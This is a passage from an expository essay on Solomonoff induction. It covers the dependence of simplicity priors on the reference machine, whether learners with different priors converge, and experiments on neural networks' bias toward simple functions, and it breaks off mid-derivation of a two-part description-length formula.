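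A natural-looking language can also be a poor reference machine. The lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function, can express any computation, but *turing complete vs turing universal* argues that it lacks a property of universal Turing machines that the proof of the invariance theorem requires. Once a universal machine has read an interpreter for a machine T, it is "locked in" and treats every later bit as input for T. In the lambda calculus one can build T and feed it translated bits, but no instruction forces the rest of the expression to consist of translated bits. A hundred zeros in a row might instead come from some compact term that T's own programs cannot use. *Lambda Calculus Prior* concludes that measures of length in different formalisms may not be equally powerful, though it concedes that the argument is informal.

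*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, the 2008 paper that described how to build a machine around a chosen string, also looks for naturalness by experiment. It runs large numbers of small machines of several kinds, counts how often they output each short string, and checks whether the different kinds converge on the same distribution. Convergence would be evidence that the usual formalisms rank short strings in similar ways, which the invariance theorem does not guarantee. However, the comparison covers only formalisms that people thought worth inventing. G is missing because nobody would choose it, so the experiment cannot show what is wrong with G.

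Another possibility is to judge machines by their usefulness. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes work in which Sunehag and Hutter started from one reference machine and studied how to construct better ones, on which high-utility programs are short. This gives a learner a reason to change its machine as it gains experience. But the procedure needs an initial machine, and it does little to break a tie between hypotheses that have been equally useful so far.

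### Physics as the machine

If no mathematical standard singles out a machine, perhaps the universe does. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes to measure the complexity of a message x by the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it:

C(x) = min { V(M) : M emits x }

The laws of nature determine which machines are physically possible, so there is no reference machine to choose. Each possible machine M gets a weight of e^(−λV(M)), where V(M) is its volume and λ is a positive number. Adding up the weights of all machines whose message begins with x gives the prior for x.

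The proposal leaves several choices open, including the value of λ. Özkural calls λ = 1 the unbiased value, but says that a smaller one may be preferable for physical reasons. Özkural favours Planck units, in which the unit of volume is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ cubic metres. With λ = 1, one extra cubic micrometre of hardware would then divide a device's weight by e^(2 × 10⁸⁶), so in practice the smallest device would always have nearly all the weight. With a small enough λ, size would hardly affect the weight.

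Volume is also only one of seven measures that Özkural defines. The other six are of energy or action (energy multiplied by time), and differ in whether they include what is used to build the device and send the message. These measures can rank devices differently, since a compact device that runs for a year may use more energy than a bulky one that finishes in a second.

Özkural concedes that science has no complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe. The universe is also an inconvenient machine for everyday problems, because it contains no special provision for them. According to Özkural, Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Özkural proposes attaching a memory bank that holds what the learner already knows. This makes the prior usable, but two learners with different memory banks can again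 disagree about which hypothesis is simpler.

Deriving the reference machine from the laws of physics is also circular, because learners discover those laws from data, and rival laws can fit the data equally well, just as green and grue do. Someone who thought the laws would change tomorrow would derive a different reference machine.

### Averaging over all machines

A learner unwilling to choose could try to use every machine at once. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines a prior of this kind. Each universal machine Uᵢ gets a weight H(Uᵢ), and the probability of the data x is the weighted average of the probabilities that the separate Solomonoff priors give it:

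P(x) = Σ H(Uᵢ) × M_Uᵢ(x), summed over all the machines

Young proves that any such average is a Solomonoff prior, obtainable from a single universal machine. This is because each Solomonoff prior is already a weighted average of hypotheses, so averaging several of them gives the same hypotheses with new weights. Conversely, every Solomonoff prior can be written as an average over all the machines.

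Suppose the average includes only Python and G. After ten zeros, Python favours "zeros forever" over the switch to ones by 1,000 to 1, and G favours the switch by 1,000 to 1. If the two machines have equal weights, the average odds are even. If Python has a weight of 90% and G has 10%, the odds are about 9 to 1 for "zeros forever", the ratio of the weights. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of machine with a choice of how much weight to give each one.

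Universal machines cannot all get equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to 1. Young's bound on the method's errors therefore depends on the choice of weights. Under this bound, the excess error is at most the complexity of the true source of the data, measured using those weights.

Young uses the weights to let the learner train on a set of sequences, shifting weight towards machines that predicted the earlier ones well, and then apply what it has learned to a new sequence. The aim is not to find a neutral prior. The starting weights are an ordinary inductive bias, which experience can correct wherever the machines have made different predictions.

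### Agreeing on a machine by convention

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using a "Schelling point" reference machine, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Similarly, drivers don't need a reason to prefer the left side of the road to the right, as long as they all choose the same one. The machine would be minimal, and people could select it for its closeness to physics and for keeping the constants in the theory small.

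Learners who share a reference machine could still use their preferred programming languages. In the proposal, a learner's standard of simplicity comes from the shared machine U and a store of data q, which holds everything the learner knows or can look up. If q contains interpreters for three languages, a program in any of them needs only a short pointer to the right interpreter. The choice of shared machine then hardly matters, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine can put an interpreter for it in q.

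But this flexibility leaves room for disagreement. Suppose two learners share U and have the same thousand interpreters in q, but one lists Python first and G last, and the other swaps them. In the code that Ebtekar and colleagues use for whole numbers, the number 1 takes 1 bit and the number 1,000 takes 19. Each learner therefore needs 18 more bits to use the other's favourite language than to use its own, which corresponds to a factor of about 260,000 in the odds. Ebtekar and colleagues state that q is not a universal constant, and they track its influence in their bounds.

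People who can discuss which reference machine to adopt can make their priors agree by convention, just as they could agree to call emeralds green. But such a convention would not explain why learners who have never communicated should settle on the same hypothesis.

### Conclusions that hold on every machine

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets out a theory that avoids choosing a reference machine. In this structured debate, Müller defends the view that first-person states are more fundamental than the physical world, and that a form of Solomonoff induction fixes the chances of what a person will experience next. These chances depend on the machine, so Müller counts only what holds for every universal machine as a prediction of the theory.

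This restriction is less drastic than it sounds, because the ratio between the probabilities that two universal machines' Solomonoff priors assign to a sequence never passes a fixed bound, however long the sequence. Ordinary coin models can differ far more. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as probable with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as with a fair coin, and the ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. Müller compares the rule to some calculations in physics that are valid only when a certain quantity is small, which physicists use without defining "small" exactly.

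The drawback is that the theory gives no definite probabilities. Müller advises anyone who wants them to pick a prior well in advance and keep it. On every machine, a long enough run of ones makes the next bit almost certain to be a one. But for any particular length, someone can design a machine like G that flips its output from the next bit onwards. The rule therefore cannot break a tie between two short hypotheses unless the difference in their complexity is too large for any machine under consideration to reverse. McQueen's objections in the debate concern other matters, such as what "self" means in the theory.

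Under any prior, even one that favors grue-like hypotheses, at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. The same reasoning applies to any threshold, so if there are infinitely many hypotheses, all those beyond some length must be very improbable. Every prior therefore follows a kind of Occam's razor, but that length can be arbitrarily large. A learner can still prefer longer hypotheses to shorter ones throughout any finite list, and every tie that anyone has to resolve is between hypotheses on a finite list.

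### The machine as a fact about the learner

Another approach is to find out which machine a learner actually uses, rather than which one it should use. Ebtekar and colleagues take a step in this direction by replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, the length of the shortest pointer that leads a particular learner to a piece of information. For someone with no other resources, the shortest way to specify *Hamlet* is to write out the text. Someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a learner its *information vantage point*.

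A Solomonoff predictor that works from its own vantage point is provably hard to beat. Up to a constant, a rival can do better on some data only to the extent that its code contains information about those data that the predictor lacks.

This helps explain why some hypotheses look contrived. Take functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits these examples and predicts f(0) = 0. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them, but predicts f(0) = 9. A learner could easily have picked f(x) = x after the first example. Nobody has an accessible way to pick the cubic before seeing all three, because that would mean building equivalent information into the method. For any learner like us, the cubic is therefore tailored to the data.

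The explanation is intentionally relative to a vantage point. It also doesn't help break ties between hypotheses that are both easy to think of. For example, "double the input" and "add three" both fit f(3) = 6, and most people could have named both rules before seeing any data.

To find a learner's machine, a researcher can look at which rules the learner finds easy. Suppose that one learner has "and", "or" and "not" built in. Another has only NAND, which means "not both" and is enough to define every other operation of this kind. For the first learner, "red or round" takes one operation and "not both red and round" takes two. For the second, "not both red and round" takes one operation and "red or round" takes three:

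red or round = (red NAND red) NAND (round NAND round)

If both learners prefer shorter rules, the first should learn "red or round" from fewer examples, and the second should learn "not both red and round" from fewer.

The psychologists Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman used this idea in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). They taught people rule-based concepts in large-scale experiments and compared the learners' progress with the learning curves that different sets of built-in operations predict. The best match was a rich set of logical operations, larger than logic strictly requires. It included quantifiers over objects, such as "every" and "some", but not the more powerful quantifiers over sets or properties. A language built only from NAND, which is about as small as a logical language can be, fit less well. This result counts against the rule of choosing the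 smallest machine, at least as a description of people.

Any prior can be made to look like a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable code, so a reference machine's good fit to behaviour means little by itself. The fit is informative if researchers restrict the candidate machines beforehand and the chosen machine also predicts judgements that weren't used to choose it.

Even a successful fit would support a weaker claim than premise 3. It would show that people agree on what is simple because they have similar built-in operations, which may come from similar brains or a similar upbringing. We would then need experiments to find out whether two kinds of learner share a standard of simplicity.

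### Short programs and few entities

All these replies assume that a simpler theory is one with a shorter program. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* objects that length is a property of how someone writes a theory down. It argues that when people call a theory simple, they are usually thinking of its ontology, such as how many entities it includes and how uniform its laws are.

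Program length and the number of things that exist can give opposite rankings of simplicity. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a short program can print the entire library, while directions to one of its books are generally as complex as the book's text. The library is therefore simpler than most of its books by program length, though far less simple than any one of them by the number of things that exist.

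The essay favors a prior with two levels. The learner first divides its confidence equally among broad theories, each with its own basic entities, and then divides each theory's share among the specific hypotheses within it. Suppose there are two theories, one with 10 hypotheses and one with 1,000. Each hypothesis in the first theory gets 1/20, and each hypothesis in the second gets 1/2,000. If one from each fits the data equally well, the hypothesis from the less flexible theory is 100 times as probable, even though the learner never assumed that simple theories are more likely.

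How much confidence a learner gives each theory depends on how the theories are counted. The essay's example is Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, which could be two theories or two versions of a single theory, that planets move in circles. If there is one other rival and confidence is split equally at each level, each of the two gets a third of the learner's confidence when they are counted separately and a quarter when they are counted as one theory. The author expects reasonable ways of counting to lead to similar conclusions, but admits to not having examined this closely.

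A commenter on the essay replies that program length can accommodate any such preference. Networks of causes and effects can carry out any computation, so one could build a universal machine whose programs describe causal networks, and simple networks would have short programs. The same is possible for any other ontology that can support general computation. The essay suggests that the best solution may be a language that makes it easy to state a hypothesis in terms of its ontology. But then the learner must choose an ontology before it can measure simplicity, and simplicity was supposed to explain how learners come to share an ontology.

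In the two-lamp example, Alice's model has a hidden switch that Bob's lacks, so Bob's is simpler by a count of entities. In a language with a single built-in term for "two things with a common cause", Alice's might be simpler instead. Carol's model, the mirror image of Bob's, has the same number of entities and links, so counting cannot decide between those two.

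## Whether learners with different simplicity priors come to agree

Two learners who measure program length on different machines can start with very different priors, but they may come to agree as they see more data. Rathmanner and Hutter give the standard reply to worries about the reference machine. They say the choice matters only for short sequences, since predictions depend less on the machine as the sequence grows. Neth calls this the *convergence reply*. If this reply works, learners could end up agreeing even if premise 3 is false and they have no common standard of simplicity.

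### Dominance and the cost of a bad prior

The reply rests on a simple property of weighted averages. Suppose a learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses and gives hypothesis i a weight of w(i). The probability of a sequence x is then

P(x) = Σ w(i) × Pᵢ(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

P(x) ≥ w(i) × Pᵢ(x)

This property is called *dominance*. It limits how much the learner can lose by not knowing in advance which hypothesis is best. The usual measure of loss is *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that actually came up loses −log₂ q bits, so a probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence. The mixture's extra loss compared with hypothesis i, known as its *regret*,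 is therefore

−log₂ P(x) − (−log₂ Pᵢ(x)) = −log₂ [P(x) / Pᵢ(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(i)

Sterkenburg points out that this bound holds for every sequence, however long. With a simplicity prior's weights, the right-hand side is at most the hypothesis's complexity K. If a 30-bit hypothesis gives every correct bit probability 1, the mixture loses at most 30 bits in total. It can therefore give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times, even over a billion bits.

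On a machine where the same hypothesis takes 50 bits, the limit is 50 times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even on terrible machines.

The total bound can be far too pessimistic after a learner has seen some data. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits, so the total bound allows roughly a million errors. But after the first copy, "repeat what you have seen" is a very short description of the rest, and a bound based on that description allows only a few more errors. Two learners whose machines assign the image different complexities will both make few errors on the second copy.

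### Merging of opinions

A small regret does not by itself mean that two learners expect the same future. For that, Neth uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let p and q be two priors over infinite sequences, and suppose that q gives a positive probability to every event to which p does. Then, with probability 1 according to p,

the largest difference |p(A | first n bits) − q(A | first n bits)| over all events A → 0 as n grows

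The event A can be about the next bit or about the whole infinite remainder of the sequence. Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*.

Two Solomonoff priors meet the condition in both directions. If machine U can run V's programs through an interpreter that is *a* bits long, then U's prior gives every sequence at least 2^(−a) times the probability that V's prior does. An interpreter that lets V run U's programs gives a similar bound in the other direction. Neither learner rules out anything that the other allows, so each assigns probability 1 to their predictions merging. Each learner's predictions also converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities of any process that a computer could simulate with random bits.

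A coin example shows how quickly this can happen. One learner favours "the coin is fair" over "the coin lands heads 90% of the time" by 1,024 to 1, and another favours the biased coin by the same odds. Their prior odds differ by a factor of about a million, or 20 bits. Suppose the coin is biased, and nine of every ten flips land heads.

| Flips | First learner's odds | Second learner's odds | First learner's chance of heads | Second learner's chance of heads |
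|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for fair | 1,024 to 1 for biased | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 26 to 1 for fair | 41,000 to 1 for biased | 51.5% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 1.5 to 1 for biased | 1.6 million to 1 for biased | 74.2% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 61 to 1 for biased | 64 million to 1 for biased | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| 40 | 2,400 to 1 for biased | 2.5 billion to 1 for biased | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The ratio between the two learners' odds is about a million in every row. Evidence can't shrink it, because both learners multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio. But evidence pushes both sets of odds so far in one direction that the learners' predictions become nearly the same.

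Each flip in this example favours the biased coin by 0.53 bits on average, so a shift of 20 bits takes about 38 flips. If the rival hypotheses were a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, the same shift would take about 69,000 flips.

While two hypotheses fit the data equally well, as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do, the shift has not begun. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and Neth accepts that it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

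Rathmanner and Hutter suggest lengthening a short sequence by putting everything the learner already knows in front of it, including all of science. This helps whenever the earlier data bear on the question. It does not help with hypotheses that fit the earlier data equally well, such as "the laws of nature hold forever" and "the laws of nature hold until tomorrow". A learner can still favour the second if that hypothesis has the shorter program on the learner's reference machine.

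The choice of machine still affects predictions late in a sequence. After a run of n ones, the Solomonoff predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), according to Rathmanner and Hutter. A zero is therefore slightly more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a switch at a round number is easier to describe. Which numbers count as round depends on the machine, so two learners will give a zero extra probability at different points. On any machine, these probabilities add up to a finite total, so they must become arbitrarily small as the run gets longer.

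### Sequences on which agreement never comes

The merging theorem allows exceptions, as long as they have probability zero. Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Saarinen's (2025) thesis on Solomonoff's theory describes a related result by Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik, in which the predictor fails to converge on a specific type of data string.

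This is consistent with dominance, which keeps the two predictors' total losses within a constant of each other, because predictors can meet that condition and still disagree forever. Suppose one predictor gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 at odd steps and 1/4 at even steps, and the other does the reverse. Their total losses never differ by more than 1 bit, but their predictions differ by 25 percentage points at every step.

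A process that a computer can simulate using random bits has zero probability of producing a sequence on which two Solomonoff predictors disagree forever. The exceptions therefore matter only if the world is not computable in this sense. Rathmanner and Hutter think every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg finds this claim hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as anyone knows, the computability restrictions on statisticians do not apply to nature.

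### Neth's dilemma

A more serious limit is that the guarantee of convergence may not apply to real learners. No program can compute a Solomonoff prior, so a real learner has to use a computable approximation, and Neth argues that the guarantee doesn't hold for these approximations.

The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that it fails to predict. At each step, we compute the probability the predictor gives to the next bit being 1. If that probability is below one half, we make the next bit 1. Otherwise, we make it 0. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so every computable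 predictor fails on some computable sequence.

Solomonoff's method is not computable, but Sterkenburg argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this only partly protects it from Putnam's argument. A program can approximate the prior probability of a sequence from below, with estimates that never fall. The prior belongs to the class of functions with this property and dominates the whole class. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and no program can approximate all the predictions from below. If one could, a program could wait until the predictor favours a 1, insert a 0, and repeat, producing a computable sequence that the predictor repeatedly gets wrong.

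For a predictor that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero, Putnam's recipe produces a sequence of zeros. Suppose a second learner is 99% sure that the bits come from a fair coin and gives the remaining 1% to "zeros forever". Before any data, the two learners' probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point. After twenty zeros, the second learner favours "zeros forever" over a fair coin by more than 10,000 to 1, while the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and "zeros forever" a probability of 0. As the zeros continue, the gap between their probabilities that every later bit will be zero approaches 100 percentage points.

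Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that this kind of outcome is general. If one learner gives positive probability to an event to which the other gives zero probability, the first must also give positive probability to the two becoming *polarised*, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement. In the example, that probability is 1%.

Every computable approximation of a Solomonoff prior rules out some computable sequence, and different approximations can rule out different ones. The dilemma follows:

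- A learner who uses the exact prior has the guarantee of convergence but cannot compute any predictions.
- A learner who uses an approximation can compute predictions but may disagree with other such learners forever.

Choosing a single reference machine would not be enough to restore the guarantee, because two methods of approximating the same prior may also differ. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events would force them all to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That is a substantive assumption about the world, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid such assumptions.

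Neth doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior, since whatever the system represents and acts on seems to be computable. This would be a problem for a defender who says that the exact prior represents the learner's real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for calculating. Sterkenburg adds that calling a method an approximation is not very informative, because any computable method is an approximation for some choice of machine and some limit on computation.

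Neth's argument shows that agreement lacks a guarantee, not that real approximations will diverge. Li and Teng prove that something survives on average. They consider a predictor trained to approximate the Solomonoff mixture on machine U and tested on worlds drawn from the simplicity prior of another machine, V. If the two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits and the approximation falls short by η bits on average, the predictor's average total squared error exceeds that of V's own mixture by at most an amount of order

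c + 4^c × η

This upper bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence, but it can still be enormous. With c = 20 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 11 billion. The approximation would have to be accurate to within about a trillionth of a bit to bring that term below 1. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little for two learners whose machines differ by even 20 bits.

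### Why a complete tie stays where it started

In a complete tie, every likelihood ratio is 1, so two learners who start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in opposite directions still have those odds after a billion observations. In the coin example, the ratio between the learners' odds also stayed the same, but the evidence shifted both learners' odds until their disagreement no longer mattered.

Suppose one learner is nearly sure of Alice's model of the two lamps, which includes a hidden switch, and another is nearly sure of Bob's, in which the right lamp copies the left. They make nearly the same predictions about the lamps before the first observation, but they will never come to agree about whether the switch exists. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers events in the data, because the existence of the switch is not such an event.

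The Solomonoff prior hides the disagreement completely, because it adds together all the programs that produce the same output. Suppose that on machine U, the instructions for simulating the lamps with a switch take 40 bits and the instructions for simulating them by copying take 42. After the instructions, both programs use further random bits as coin flips to decide when the lamps light. Their combined weight is

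2^(−40) + 2^(−42) = 1.25 × 2^(−40)

The switch program contributes 80% of this and the copying program 20%. On machine V the shares might be reversed. Either way, every prediction about the lamps is the same, and the shares never change because both programs fit all the data equally well.

Rathmanner and Hutter would not count this as a failure, because they argue that from a purely practical point of view only predictions matter, not the models behind them. That position is reasonable for a theory of prediction, but it also means that convergence in prediction never determines which ontology the learners adopt, however much data they share. Agreement about predictions would extend to the hidden parts only if the models themselves met further conditions.

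### What simplicity contributes

Many writers think the success of Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor. According to *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, they argue that Solomonoff predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity is reliable.

But the proof of reliability doesn't use the preference for simplicity. The regret bound requires only that w(i) be greater than zero. A learner could give a 5-bit hypothesis a weight of 2^(−50) and a 50-bit hypothesis a weight of 2^(−5). Its regret would be at most 50 bits against the first and 5 against the second, and it would still converge on whichever was true. Sterkenburg concludes that the guarantee comes from universal dominance, meaning that the mixture gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class.

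Even the link between short programs and high weights depends on how the prior is described. It is usually described as the output distribution of a universal machine fed with fair coin flips. Sterkenburg shows that many other random sources, combined with suitable machines, generate the same class of priors. If a source produces 1s 90% of the time and 0s otherwise, a program of fifty 1s has a probability of about 0.5%, while a program of five 0s has a probability of 0.001%. The longer program is about 500 times as likely, despite being ten times as long.

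On this view, the method's real assumption is that a program can at least approximate the source of the data. If that is true, the method is reliable, but only because the assumption was built into its list of hypotheses.

A defender of Occam's razor can answer that the errors a learner makes before it succeeds also matter, because its life is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on total squared error is about 0.69 × K, where K is the source's complexity in bits, so it is about 69 for a 100-bit source. A prior that gave the same source a weight of 2^(−1,000) would have a bound of about 690. Simplicity weights therefore limit these errors if the world is simple.

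This answer needs evidence that the world is simple, and Rathmanner and Hutter offer some. Compression programs that look for repeated structure work especially well on pictures of natural scenery, and numbers with low complexity turn up unusually often on the internet. The evidence is relevant, but it makes the razor an empirical claim about our surroundings. It also relies on ordinary ways of measuring complexity, and a learner with a gruesome machine would measure the same surroundings differently.

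The defender's other answer, which doesn't assume a simple world, is that a learner with no idea how to set its weights risks little by using simplicity weights. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the Solomonoff mixture's expected log loss exceeds that of any computable mixture of hypotheses by at most about K bits, where K is the complexity of the rival mixture. But this guarantee also comes from dominance, and it holds for the Solomonoff prior of every universal machine, including machines that favour grue.

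The case for the razor is therefore strongest in ties on the data, where the choice of hypothesis affects how many errors a learner makes before the evidence decides between them. The razor cannot reduce errors in a complete tie.

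## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

Researchers can test premise 2, that learners prefer simpler hypotheses, on neural networks. A network's *architecture* (its fixed design) and its random starting weights can together act as a prior, even though nobody writes one down.

### A prior that comes from random weights

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results and an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed *activation function* to the total. Training changes the weights and offsets a little at a time to reduce the errors on the training examples, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD).

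Even a single unit favours some functions before any training. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and answers yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

If the weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit outputs yes for every input in 27.7% of draws and no for every input in another 27.7%. The rule "yes only when both inputs are 1" appears in 1.5% of draws. It is rare because it needs a negative offset whose size is greater than either weight but less than their sum. "Always yes" is more common because it needs only a positive offset and weights that are not too negative.

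The same thing happens in large networks. Each setting of the weights and offsets, together called the *parameters*, makes the network compute one function, but a function can have many settings or very few. This relation is the *map from parameters to functions*, and it gives every function f a probability:

P(f) = the probability that randomly drawn parameters make the network compute f

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) proposes that this bias is why networks with far more parameters than training examples still predict well. If training picked at random among the parameter settings that fit the data, P(f) would be a Bayesian prior, and the odds between two functions that fit equally well would be P(f₁)/P(f₂). But SGD does not pick at random, so experiments have to show whether it also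 favors functions with higher P(f).

### Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) reports such experiments on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. The networks learned functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function's outputs, listed in a fixed order, form a string of 128 bits. There are therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

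To estimate P(f), Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K(f) with a method based on the 1976 Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm cuts the string into words, starting a new word at each pattern that has not appeared earlier. A repetitive string therefore has fewer words than a string of coin flips of the same length.

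Earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found that the probabilities stay below a limit that falls exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b do not depend on the function. Under this limit, a complex function cannot have a high probability, but a simple function can still have a low one, so the limit does not guarantee that the simpler of two functions is more probable.

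Mingard and colleagues found that for an ordinary network P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K(f)), the form of the simplicity prior. This particular rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two factors cancel, so the total probability of all functions at a given complexity is about the same at every level:

2^K functions × a probability of 2^(−K) each = a constant

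A slightly weaker bias would not offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity. If P(f) fell as 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 100 would then together come up 256 times as often as functions of complexity 20, even though each would be far less likely than any one of those simpler functions.

To test whether the bias causes good predictions, Mingard and colleagues needed a way to weaken it. The bias changes with the spread of the random weights in networks that use the activation function tanh, but hardly changes in networks that use the common function ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. At a weight spread of 1, the tanh network behaved much like a ReLU network. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions so outnumber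 simple ones that random draws produced mostly complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Any combination of outputs on the unseen inputs fits the training examples, so 2⁶⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, are tied on the data. A learner that chose among these functions at random, with equal probability, predicted no better than chance. When the true function was simple, the network with a weight spread of 1 made far fewer errors than the one with a spread of 8. Both did badly when the true function was very complex.

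The 1,000 runs for each true function started from different random weights and did not all end at the same function. So even networks with the same architecture and the same strong preference for simplicity can break a tie in different ways, because a distribution that favours simple functions still spreads its probability over many of them. The most common result was typically simpler than the true function with the stronger bias and more complex with the weaker one.

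Mingard and colleagues also checked whether P(f) could predict the outcome of training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending at a function should be proportional to P(f) times the chance that the function fits the training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For a calculation based on this rule, they grouped functions by complexity and used the five most accurate ones at each level. The results closely matched the complexities that SGD reached, for several true functions and training-set sizes. In this small problem, therefore, most of the preference for simple functions was present before training began.

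The evidence for larger problems is less direct because the systems were too big for the full Bayesian calculation. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), increasing the weight spread or the number of layers raised both the prior probability of complex functions and the error rate on new images. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the progress of large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds, which P(f) does not measure.

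### Measures of complexity that agree and disagree

Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give results similar to Lempel-Ziv's. Valle-Pérez and colleagues describe two of them. *Entropy* depends only on the proportion of 0s and 1s in the string, and is highest when the two are equally common. *Boolean complexity* is the number of operations in a small formula that expresses the function as "and" combinations joined by "or".

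Measures can agree on the overall trend and still disagree about particular functions, as the table shows for seven inputs.

| Function | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
| The value of the first input | Highest | Low | Low |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd | Highest | Low | Highest |
| A typical random function | Near highest | High | High |

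The function that checks for an odd number of 1s has a very regular string, because at every scale each half is either a copy of the other or its exact opposite. But a formula of this type has to list all 64 cases separately. If this function and another predicted equally well, the choice of measure could decide which counted as simpler.

The Lempel-Ziv measure also depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. In the usual order, the string for "the value of the first input" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Shuffling the list would make this string look random and give it a high Lempel-Ziv complexity, but P(f) would stay the same. The result about networks therefore relies on a natural ordering, much as program length relies on a natural machine.

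For networks that process images, researchers measure how much the output varies. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) added up all the rises and falls in the output along a straight line from one training input to another. They found that this sum, called *total variation*, correlates closely with a measure that splits the output into slow and fast waves.

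The agreement did not hold in a test on larger models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images with text, and made the activation functions progressively smoother to strengthen the simplicity bias. In one version of CLIP, a measure based on total variation stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while their own measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in the image, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. In a second version, their measure also rose overall, but with a dip.

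Chang and colleagues explain that total variation reflects a function's size as well as its complexity. The line y = 10x has ten times the total variation of y = x over the same interval, but it is just as straight. Their test also has a weakness, because they assume that smoother activation functions strengthen the bias toward simple functions and then favour the measure that shows this.

### From a simple cue to a complex one

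In the experiments on seven inputs, all the surviving functions fit the training data perfectly. More often, a simple hypothesis fits fairly well and a complex one fits better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this case with the two-part description length, which adds the bits for the hypothesis to the bits for the data. If a network behaves like an ideal compressor, then after N examples it should settle on the model p that minimises

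L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the length of the model's description, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label with p instead of the true probabilities. The number of bits needed with the true probabilities is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

The model cost is paid once, while the data cost grows with every example. A complex model therefore overtakes a simple one when N reaches

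N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

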